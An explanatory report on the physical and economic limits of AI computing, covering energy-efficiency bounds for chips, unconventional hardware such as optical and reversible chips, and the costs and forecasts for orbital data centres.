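*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, converts this into a limit for AI chips. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two and returns one, so it loses eight bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to ten erasures, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimated that chips at the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

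The answer is nearly the same for Rubin, a chip from 2026. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can do 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. That is 7 × 10¹² per joule, including the electricity for cooling and networking, which leaves a gap of 6.6 orders of magnitude. The precision has to be stated because it changes the result so much. The same site can do 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10¹³ when training with 4-bit numbers.

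### The nearer limit for transistors

Ordinary transistors will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much room they have left. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from silicon transistors.) They add up two costs for each operation, the energy lost in switching transistors and the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

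E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Range | What sets the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy lost per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | reliable switching needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's energy, or more |
| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare multiplier; a multiplier with control circuits |
| C, capacitance of the wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | ten times better than today; no change |
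| L, wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm | smallest plausible transistors; an industry forecast for 2037 |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | lowest practical voltage; an industry forecast |

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, which they rated on 16-bit numbers, they divided by 16, because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits. That leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement on the H100. The uncertainty is large, and their summary gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

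The table puts both limits on the same 8-bit basis.

| | 8-bit operations per joule | Compared with a Rubin data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Limit for ordinary transistors | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170 times |
| Landauer's limit at ten erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million times |

The same calculations suggest that ten erasures is a very generous assumption. Even with the most favourable values for switching and no energy spent on wires, the transistors of Ho and colleagues would manage about 3 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per joule, a hundredth of Forethought's bound. Real chips are much less efficient than a bare multiplier. A 16-bit multiplier needs perhaps 4,800 transistors, but the H100 has roughly ten times that many for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, even if only a third of its transistors serve that purpose.

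If ordinary chips improve by 40 per cent a year, a 170-fold gain would take about 15 years. They could therefore keep improving until the early 2040s, after many of the forecast dates for AGI. If they can improve only 50-fold over the H100, which came out in 2022, they would reach that limit by about 2034 at the same rate.

### Software and factories have room too

Forethought also estimated limits for the other two sources of effective compute. For software, it started from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. It assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations and that each would be as useful as one of the brain's, which leaves five orders of magnitude to gain. It added four to ten more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The midpoint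 of the total is about 12 orders of magnitude.

That estimate depends heavily on the size of the future model. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts recent training runs at about 10²⁶ operations. If a model trained with that many operations learned as much as a person, the same calculation would give six to 12 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of nine.

Forethought measured growth in chip production by the energy available to run the chips. It said that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together these increases give five orders of magnitude, and capturing all the sun's output would add another nine, for a total of 14. Part of the hundredfold increase in AI's share has already happened. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centres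 at about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which is nearly 1 per cent of the world's average electricity generation if they run at full power.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. One reader objected that the three estimates differ greatly in quality. The limit on production is well grounded because the sun's output is well known, but the reader considered the limits on software and chip technology extremely speculative. The note also estimates only where progress must end, leaving out the human constraints that could slow it much earlier, so it is not evidence that any particular chip will arrive soon.

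### Computing with light

The transistor limit applies only to chips that are digital, represent information as electric charge, erase bits as they work, and keep memory separate from logic. Designers of unconventional chips try to avoid at least one of these features.

Optical chips represent numbers as properties of light, such as brightness or phase. In one common design, beams carrying the inputs pass through elements that change each beam by a set amount, then overlap so that their effects add up. A single pass of light thus multiplies the inputs by a matrix, the grid of learned numbers that makes up most of a neural network.

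Optical chips have advanced a long way since 2017, when a well-known one could recognise vowels. In April, the Oxford company Lumai (2026) announced Iris Nova, a server that it says runs the language model Llama in real time, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lumai also claims that the server uses up to 90 per cent less energy than "conventional architectures", a tenfold saving at best.

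Iris Nova is for inference, which means running finished models rather than training them. The company told SemiWiki that the system does matrix arithmetic with light and runs its software on a standard digital chip. The words "up to" and "conventional" leave the comparison vague, and competing chips are improving quickly. Nvidia says that its Rubin system produces up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of words that language models write) per megawatt as the previous generation. Both figures come from developers and describe favourable cases, but they suggest that an optical server must beat a chip bought this year by a wide margin to change much.

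In November the German company Q.ANT demonstrated a language model that uses light for a smaller part of its computation. Q.ANT's chip performs a mathematical operation called a Fourier transform in place of one computationally demanding step in the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. An AMD graphics chip works alongside it. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), the announcement included no speed or energy comparison. Fakti.bg's *Light replaces current in computing* cites initial estimates of up to 30 times the efficiency of silicon for specific calculations, but tests in real conditions are still to come.

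A 30-fold saving on one step can be small overall. If a step uses a fraction f of the energy and the new chip does it s times more efficiently, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

times as efficient. If the optical step accounts for a fifth of a model's energy, a 30-fold saving on it makes the model only 1.24 times as efficient.

### Conversion and memory

Even when light does most of the arithmetic, the numbers begin and end as electrical signals. A converter has to turn each digital input into an analogue signal, and another has to turn each result back. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, one input requires n² multiplications but only about 2n of these conversions. Loading the matrix itself requires another n² conversions, which b inputs can share if the chip processes them together. The energy per multiplication is therefore roughly

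e = e_light + c × (2/n + 1/b)

where c is the energy of one conversion. Suppose that c is one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) and n is 1,000. With one input at a time, conversion adds about a picojoule to each multiplication, which is more than the arithmetic costs on a digital chip. With 1,000 inputs it adds only 0.003. A study cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for language models, finding that optics saves energy chiefly with large models and large batches.

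*Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) describes a design that includes these costs. It would run a model with 175 billion parameters at 8-bit precision and perform 74 trillion operations per joule. The converters would use more power than any other component. The paper claims the design is about a hundred times as efficient as modern digital electronics, but it is only about ten times as efficient as a whole Rubin data centre. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw 2.44 times as much power as their graphics chips alone. If that ratio holds for Rubin, the design is about four times as efficient as the chips themselves.

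The energy needed to read the model from memory can wipe out an advantage of this kind. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from ordinary memory chips takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit parameter therefore takes about 80 picojoules, while using it takes about 0.3, for one multiplication and one addition. A chip that serves many requests at once can fetch each parameter once for all of them. The table shows what happens if a new chip cuts the energy used for arithmetic to a tenth and changes nothing else.

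| Requests sharing each fetch | Ordinary chip, per use | New chip, per use | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 pJ | 80.03 pJ | almost none |
| 100 | 1.1 pJ | 0.83 pJ | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.38 pJ | 0.11 pJ | 3.5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.31 pJ | 0.04 pJ | 8 times |

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), a blog post by a company that has built an optical processor, acknowledges that there is no clear practical solution for memory. The company presents the processor as research for the future and says its present business is using light to connect chips. Connecting chips may be the better use of the technology. Sending a bit from one chip to another electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, but no physical law requires that energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data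 any distance without using energy. But a writer quoted in the same essay argues that light's long wavelength makes optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip.

### Computing inside the memory

Analogue in-memory chips avoid most fetches by doing the arithmetic where the parameters are stored. In a typical design, each memory cell holds a parameter as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell. When a voltage is applied, the cell multiplies it by the conductance to produce a current. The currents from many cells then add up in a shared wire.

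This removes the largest entry in the memory table, but the results are noisy because conductances drift and vary from cell to cell. The chip also needs converters like those of an optical processor, and a cell for every parameter it keeps. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

In 2025 a group at the German research centre in Jülich designed in-memory hardware for the attention mechanism. In simulation, a language model adapted to it performed about as well as GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The group estimated that attention would use up to 10,000 times less energy on this hardware than on a graphics chip, but the estimate excludes the rest of the model. If attention accounted for a third of the model's energy use, eliminating that third would make the whole model only 1.5 times as energy-efficient.

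IBM's NorthPole, a related digital design, is closer to the market. It places memory beside its processing circuits and uses ordinary digital arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on image tasks. Because this gain comes from a working chip, it is better evidence than a ten-thousandfold gain in a simulation, but it doesn't show how NorthPole would perform on a large language model.

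### Using noise, and recovering energy

Ordinary chips spend energy to keep random noise from flipping their bits, while thermodynamic chips use that noise to draw random samples. Many AI systems rely on such samples, for example to generate a picture, and ordinary chips imitate the randomness with a lot of arithmetic. In a thermodynamic chip, each circuit fluctuates between 0 and 1 by itself. Adjustable voltages control the share of time it spends at 1, and links between neighbouring circuits make some patterns more likely than others. Once the settings are right, reading the circuits gives a sample.

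In 2025 the American company Extropic estimated that such chips could generate tiny pictures of clothing, a standard beginner's test, with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics chip uses. The estimate came from a model of a future system. It applies to a kind of AI program designed for the hardware, so to get the saving for language, a company would first have to find a program of this kind that writes as well as today's language models.

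Reversible chips could in principle use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one. If it returns 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so some information has been lost. A reversible gate returns enough bits to reconstruct its inputs. When the computer no longer needs its intermediate results, it can clear them by running the steps backwards instead of erasing them.

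The circuits also have to recover the electrical energy they use. An ordinary chip charges its wires abruptly and throws most of that energy away as heat. If it raises the voltage slowly, over a time t that is much longer than the circuit's natural response time RC, the loss per charge is only about

E_loss = (RC / t) × C × V²

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Taking twice as long halves the loss, but a company then needs twice as many chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework the circuits substantially to deal with differences in signal delays.

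Vaire Computing, a British company, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy used by some simple circuits. The test did not involve AI. The company has talked about an eventual 4,000-fold improvement, perhaps 10 to 15 years away. Reversible computing would use slower circuits and need more chips, making the hardware more expensive for each calculation, so it makes most sense if electricity is scarce and chips are cheap.

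### From efficiency to months

Electricity currently costs much less than the chips it powers. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that running a $30,000 H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. A chip that cost the same but used a tenth of the power would save $2,700 out of $33,000. The buyer could then get about 9 per cent more computing for the same money, which is worth less than three weeks of progress if training compute grows fivefold a year.

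Energy efficiency matters more where power is the bottleneck. Ostrovsky reports that problems with grid connections have delayed new data centres, and that companies have built gas-fired generators on site in response. He expects American supply to keep up with demand, since anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity. If he is wrong and a company has a fixed amount of power, the total computation it can run rises in proportion to the efficiency of its chips.

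Consider a chip that arrives in five years and is ten times as efficient as today's. If ordinary chips improve by 40 per cent a year, they will be 1.4⁵, or 5.4, times as efficient by then. The gain over trend is

10 / 5.4 ≈ 1.9

A fivefold increase each year is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so this gain is worth log₁₀(1.9) / 0.7 years, or just under five months.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, supports the fivefold rate, showing that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about that fast each year since 2020. The rate may not last, because part of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and could stop growing around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Without longer runs, training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips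 sold each quarter grows more slowly still, at 2.5 times a year.

The 40 per cent figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubled every two years, which is consistent with it. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives 40 per cent alongside a doubling time of 2.7 years, and that doubling time implies a gain of only 29 per cent a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), a gain of about 32 per cent a year. The lower rate therefore deserves at least equal weight.

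| Yearly growth in compute | Months gained if ordinary chips improve 40% a year | Months gained if they improve 29% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 3.6 times | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| 2.5 times | 8.1 | 13.3 |

Delay quickly reduces the gain. If ordinary chips improved by 40 per cent a year, they would be ten times as efficient in less than seven years, so a project that slipped by two years would gain nothing. At 29 per cent a year, they would take nine years to get there. If the tenfold chip were available in quantity today, it would gain about 17 months at the fivefold rate.

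The calculation also assumes that the whole data centre becomes ten times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that graphics chips draw only about 40 per cent of the power, with the rest going to other processors, networking, cooling and losses. If the new chip replaced the graphics chips, cooling and losses shrank in proportion to the total, and everything else needed as much power per calculation as before, the site would be about 2.1 times as efficient. Ordinary chips that had improved 5.4-fold would make it 1.9 times as efficient, so the gain over trend would be about 10 per cent, or three weeks. Three weeks is pessimistic, because engineers would improve the other equipment too, but a gain of five months would require them to improve all of it tenfold.

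Larger claimed gains could still be worth years after these corrections. If whole AI systems did become 10,000 times as efficient in five years, the gain would be worth more than four and a half years at the fivefold rate. If the chip Vaire hopes for, with a 4,000-fold efficiency gain, arrived in 15 years, it would compete with ordinary chips 156 times as efficient as today's and still be worth two years. If ordinary chips had stalled at 50 times today's efficiency by then, it would be worth 2.7 years. Reversible computing is therefore more valuable the sooner transistors reach their limit.

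Operations per joule may also be a poor guide to the trend new chips have to beat. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If ordinary chips are improving that much faster at the work customers want, a developer who compares only arithmetic will overstate a new design's lead.

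## Data centres in orbit: when the question is cost

An orbital data centre would use much the same chips as one on the ground but get its power from solar panels on satellites. Engineers can already build all the main parts, so it is fairly clear that the idea is physically possible and that there is a way to develop it. In November 2025 Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, and TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* reports that it trained a language model in orbit the next month. AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports that on 25 November the American government authorised SpaceX to build a constellation of that size.

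The open question is whether computing in orbit can cost as little as computing on the ground, and when.

### Sunlight, heat and dead chips

A satellite in a "dawn-dusk" orbit circles above the line between day and night, so it almost never enters the Earth's shadow. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, about 95 per cent of the time. On the ground, sunlight peaks at about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a panel at a good site averages 28 to 32 per cent of its peak output. A solar-powered data centre on the ground also needs batteries or gas turbines for the night.

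Cooling is harder in orbit. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it as infrared light. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces,

heat shed per square metre = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ − heat absorbed

T is the panel's absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates (0.92 for the white paint that Forethought assumes). At 20 °C the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137 from the Sun and the Earth, so it sheds a net 633. At 40 °C it sheds a net 866. Shedding 100 kilowatts, roughly the heat from one rack of AI chips, therefore takes 158 square metres of panel at 20 °C or 115 at 40 °C.

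The consultancy BCG gives about 400 square metres for the same satellite. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) gets 250 even with a much hotter radiator, partly because his formula counts one radiating face and adds a quarter to the power for other equipment. Radiators of all these sizes could be built, so their weight matters more than their area. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought expects 175 to 360 from carbon-fibre panels, but nobody has flown such panels at this scale, and NASA's ground tests suggest about 90. In Forethought's worst case, where radiators don't improve on the station's design, the extra weight adds over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $250 a kilogram and $1.7 billion at $50.

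Repairs in orbit are also impractical. In a cluster of 16,384 H100s on the ground, where technicians could replace parts, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, an annual rate of about 17 per cent. Forethought assumes 9 per cent, presumably because many of the failures left the chip itself intact. At that rate, an orbital data centre would lose 38 per cent of its chips in five years, leaving the solar panels and radiators that served them unused. On average over the five years, about 20 per cent of its chips would be out of service.

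### What Google tested

Google's Project Suncatcher is the best-documented design. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) proposes flying 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart.

To test for radiation damage, researchers ran AI programs on a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, in a proton beam at a laboratory in California. With shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, 20 times the expected dose, although the researchers tested only one chip to that level.

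Radiation can also flip a bit without damaging the chip. These silent errors appeared about once every 17 rad, which in orbit means about nine a year for each chip. If a chip produced one answer per second, they would spoil roughly one answer in three million. A chatbot could tolerate this rate. But in a training cluster of 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes, and Google's researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

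Training also requires very fast connections. Present laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, while the design requires about 10,000 gigabits a second. It would use the kind of equipment that connects data centres on the ground, which needs hundreds of times more light at the receiver. Because a laser beam spreads as it travels, the satellites would fly closer together so that enough light arrives. In a laboratory test, the team sent 800 gigabits a second each way through open air, about a twelfth of the target. The test did not include the harder task of aiming lasers between moving satellites.

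*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) compares training a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 racks on the ground with training it on 8,000 satellites, each carrying a rack's worth of chips. It calculates that about 4,000 terabytes a second must cross from one half of the network to the other. A ground network can carry 28,800. Satellites arranged in a cube, with links like those of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, can carry 10, or 1/400 of what the training needs. At Google's target link speed they could carry 1,000, or a quarter of what it needs.

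The shortfall depends on his assumption that the model processes about a million tokens between exchanges. If it processed four times as many, the traffic would fall to a quarter, which the network could carry. But his estimate leaves out delays, and the usual methods send the data across the network several times. He concludes that inference in orbit looks promising, because one satellite could answer a request by itself, but that even ten years is optimistic for competitive training of the largest models there.

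### Two forecasts of the launch price

Forethought and BCG both put the present cost of reaching orbit at about $1,500 a kilogram. Google's researchers forecast it with a learning curve, the fall in unit cost by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. They found that SpaceX's price per kilogram had fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total mass it had launched:

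price = starting price × (total mass / starting mass)^(−0.32)

The exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8. For the price to fall from $1,500 to $200 a kilogram, the total mass launched must double about nine times, so SpaceX would have to launch about 520 times as much as it has so far. The tonnage depends on where the curve starts. Google's researchers start from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 a kilogram and 400 tonnes launched. From there, reaching $200 would take another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 flights a year for ten years by Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, carrying 200 tonnes each. They therefore expect the price to reach $200 by about 2035.

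The paper acknowledges that the result is very sensitive to the starting point, and that reasonable choices of data give learning rates between 18 and 24 per cent. The table keeps the paper's launch rate of 36,000 tonnes a year and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Starting point | Fall per doubling | Further mass to reach $200 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 20% | 368,000 tonnes | 10 years |
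| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 24% | 102,000 tonnes | 3 years |
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 18% | 861,000 tonnes | 24 years |
| $1,500 at 5,000 tonnes | 20% | 2.6 million tonnes | 72 years |

The last row starts from today's figures. Van Berkel reports over 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, which weigh about 5,000 tonnes at half a tonne each. The total mass launched must be higher, because this leaves out all other cargo and the satellites that have already burned up.

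The last row is also a reason to doubt the curve. If the price had followed Google's curve since Falcon Heavy, it would now be about $800. SpaceX may have cut its costs that far and kept the difference as profit, since it has little competition. In any case, its prices fell in jumps when a new rocket arrived, so another large fall depends mainly on Starship.

Forethought estimates Starship's costs directly. It assumes that a booster, the lower stage, costs $60 million to build and a ship, the upper stage, $30 million, and divides each cost by the number of flights:

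cost per kg = (booster / flights + ship / flights + cost of each flight) / payload

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Total per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95m | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41m | 180 t | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14m | 150 t | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6m | 150 t | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8m | 150 t | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9m | 150 t | $19 |

The lowest figures depend on cheaper operations as well as more flights. Forethought assumes that the cost of preparing, fuelling and launching the rocket falls from $5 million to $2 million a flight by the last row. If it stayed at $5 million, even 100 flights would only bring the figure down to $39 a kilogram.

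However, reaching $100 takes less reuse than the table suggests. If each booster flew 25 times, each ship would need to fly only four times. Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, and SpaceX has flown one more than 30 times. But a Falcon booster returns at much lower speed than a ship coming back from orbit, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem. As of early 2026, after 11 test flights, SpaceX had reused a booster but had not caught a ship or flown one twice.

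This method doesn't give a date by itself, but an assessor can use it to decide what to watch. A ship that flies four times with little repair would be better evidence that launches could cost $100 per kilogram than years of Falcon flights.

### Why the cost models disagree

Several analysts, including Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries, have compared a whole data centre in orbit with one on the ground. McCalip maintains an online calculator. TechTarget quotes the calculator's totals for 20 July 2026, and Shelbi gives the mass of its satellites in *Orbital Compute*.

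| Model | Includes chips? | Satellite mass per kW | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | yes | about 41 kg | 5 years | parity near $100/kg |
| McCalip | apparently not | 22 kg | 5 years | orbit costs 3.2 times as much |
| BCG | yes | 20 kg | 20 years | 2.5 to 3 times now, about 1.5 in a decade |
| Turyshev | no | 34 to 59 kg | varies | launch and satellite together must cost $250 to $1,000/kg |
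| Van Berkel | compares differences only | 10 kg | about 5 years | inference may be feasible |

The masses for Forethought and BCG follow from other figures they give. Forethought, for example, fits 4 gigawatts into 1,095 launches.

Including the cost of chips brings the two totals closer together, because both data centres need chips. Forethought's figures show by how much, in billions of dollars per gigawatt over five years.

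| | Total | Without $25.6bn of computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, own solar and gas | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

At a launch price of $250 a kilogram, a data centre in orbit costs 31 per cent more than the cheapest ground option with chips included, and twice as much without them. McCalip's totals are $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. TechTarget doesn't say whether these include chips, but $15.9 billion is less than the cost of the computing hardware alone in Forethought's estimate. Adding that hardware cost to both of McCalip's totals reduces the ratio of orbital to ground cost from 3.2 to about 1.8.

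BCG also includes chips, so its higher ratio needs another explanation. Over 20 years, it puts the cost at $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Chips make up about half of the orbital cost, which is more than the entire cost of the ground data centre, including its chips. BCG must therefore be assuming much higher spending on chips in orbit, probably because a failure there can mean retiring a whole satellite. Forethought instead assumes that both operators buy the same number of replacement chips, and adds only the cost of the wasted panels, radiators and launches for the orbital one. In BCG's estimate, launch makes up only about a fifth of the orbital cost, so even with free launches, orbit would be at least twice as expensive as the ground.

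In BCG's forecasts, reliability has a large effect on the cost of data centres in orbit. If launch costs fall by two-thirds and satellites weigh half as much, a data centre in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as one on the ground with a 30 per cent failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10 per cent rate. In BCG's most favourable case, with a 5 per cent failure rate and a fully reusable Starship, orbit still costs about 10 per cent more. Nobody has operated enough AI chips in orbit to know the real failure rate.

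The cost of launching a satellite is its mass multiplied by the price per kilogram. At $200 a kilogram, launching a gigawatt costs $2 billion if the satellites weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a figure van Berkel takes from Musk, and $8 billion if they weigh 40. A Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kilograms for each kilowatt its panels produce, without the rack of computers and larger radiators a data centre would need. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a way to reach Musk's figure by sandwiching each chip between a solar panel and a radiator that also serves as the frame. The proposed 150-tonne satellite would supply 16 megawatts, but it needs custom versions of almost every part.

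Turyshev's threshold covers building the satellites as well as launching them, so it looks more generous than it is. If the satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt and have to match Forethought's cheapest ground option, at $11,200 per kilowatt without chips, launch and construction together can cost at most $280 a kilogram. If launch costs $100 a kilogram, that leaves $180 for construction. Turyshev then adds communications, operations and losses. Losing 10 per cent of the satellites each year, for instance, raises the cost of the computing delivered over five years by 27 per cent.

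### What the $200 threshold compares

SpaceX and others often cite $200 a kilogram as the price at which launch could stop being the limiting cost. Google's researchers adopted this threshold and calculated what launching a Starlink satellite would then cost for each kilowatt of power. They used a mass of 575 kilograms, an estimated 28 kilowatts of solar power and a life of five years:

575 kg × $200 / (28 kW × 5 years) ≈ $820 per kilowatt per year

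At $200 a kilogram, launching the power supply costs $810 per kilowatt per year, using the researchers' unrounded figures. That is about as much as buying power on the ground, where American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the Starlink satellite it is based on carries no AI computers. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch alone would cost $1,600 per kilowatt per year. The researchers say this is not a full economic analysis. Reaching $200 a kilogram would therefore not establish cost parity, which in Forethought's model requires about half that price.

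Forethought has a separate threshold for power alone, $250 a kilogram, which depends heavily on lifetime. It compares a solar array in orbit, costing $1,198 per kilowatt and weighing 17.56 kilograms, with a ground plant that combines solar, batteries and gas for $5,590:

($5,590 − $1,198) / 17.56 kg ≈ $250 per kg

This calculation spreads the full cost of the ground plant over five years, although solar panels on the ground last for decades. If the plant lasted 20 years, the threshold would fall to about $18 without interest, or about $65 at 8 per cent interest. Forethought's comparison of whole data centres spreads the cost of ground construction over 20 years, so its $100 figure does not have this problem.

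### Musk's dates and everyone else's

According to van Berkel, Musk estimated in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing within two to three years, or by late 2028. SpaceX was more careful in the documents for its June 2026 share sale. TechTarget reports that the company gave "as early as 2028" as the date for deployment and warned investors that the project "may not achieve commercial viability". In August, according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*, Musk announced that the first launch would take place in the last quarter of 2027, with "significant scale" in 2028.

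Outside analysts expect scale later:

- Forethought thinks orbit could match ground costs between 2029 and 2031 if Starship stays on track, but doubts that it will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030.
- Bain & Company expects orbital data centres to begin scaling in the early 2030s.
- BCG thinks they could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years, still at a higher cost than the ground.

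A first satellite in 2027 would fit all of these forecasts. They differ on what happens in 2028. Cheap computing in orbit that year would require Starship to become a routinely reusable rocket almost at once.

SpaceX now has a licence and a computer for data centres in orbit. Nvidia unveiled the computer, Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes it as a redesign of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system for space. It will go into SpaceX's AI satellites, called Starmind. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) says the full constellation could carry 175 gigawatts of computing, or 175 kilowatts per satellite.

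The licence is weak evidence of how much SpaceX will launch. At Forethought's 41 kilograms per kilowatt, a million such satellites would weigh about 7 million tonnes. Replacing them every five years would take 26 Starship flights a day, or six a day at Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt. When Forethought wrote in May, American site approvals allowed 145 Starship flights a year, enough to launch about half a gigawatt. Even the 180 flights a year assumed in Google's forecast would exceed that limit.

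Rival projects are smaller or earlier in development. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied this year to launch up to 51,600 satellites, but its New Glenn rocket lifts 45 tonnes and does not reuse its upper stage. A Chinese group has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them. China's comparable heavy rocket, Long March 9, will probably not fly before 2030.

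### One launch company, and one supply of chips

SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops leading AI models. If Starship succeeds, SpaceX could be the only company with cheap heavy launch for several years. Forethought estimates that its rivals are three to five years behind. SpaceX would launch its own data centres at cost and set the price for other AI companies. Google's researchers cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75 per cent. At that margin, a launch that costs SpaceX $93 a kilogram would cost a customer $372. SpaceX's data centres would then cost about the same in orbit as on the ground, while Google or Anthropic would pay well above the $250 a kilogram at which Forethought finds orbit uncompetitive. Competition from Blue Origin could narrow the difference, but probably not in the first years.

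Jurisdiction is less clear in orbit than on the ground, where a data centre must follow local law. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. But the owner, the ground stations and the customers may all be in other countries, and Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit the ambiguity. BCG sees sovereignty as a selling point, because a government could process sensitive records without sending them through foreign networks. That works only if the government controls the satellite, because renting an American one puts the records under American jurisdiction.

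The American government would have a great deal of control over SpaceX's constellation in particular, because the satellites depend mainly on two federal agencies, one for launches and one for radio licences, while a ground data centre usually needs permission from many local authorities. Officials could speed up or stop the whole programme with a few decisions, and no company could hide thousands of launches. An AI model in orbit would be harder to steal by bribing staff or breaking into a building, but hostile countries could track the satellites and shoot them down, or fill their orbit with debris.

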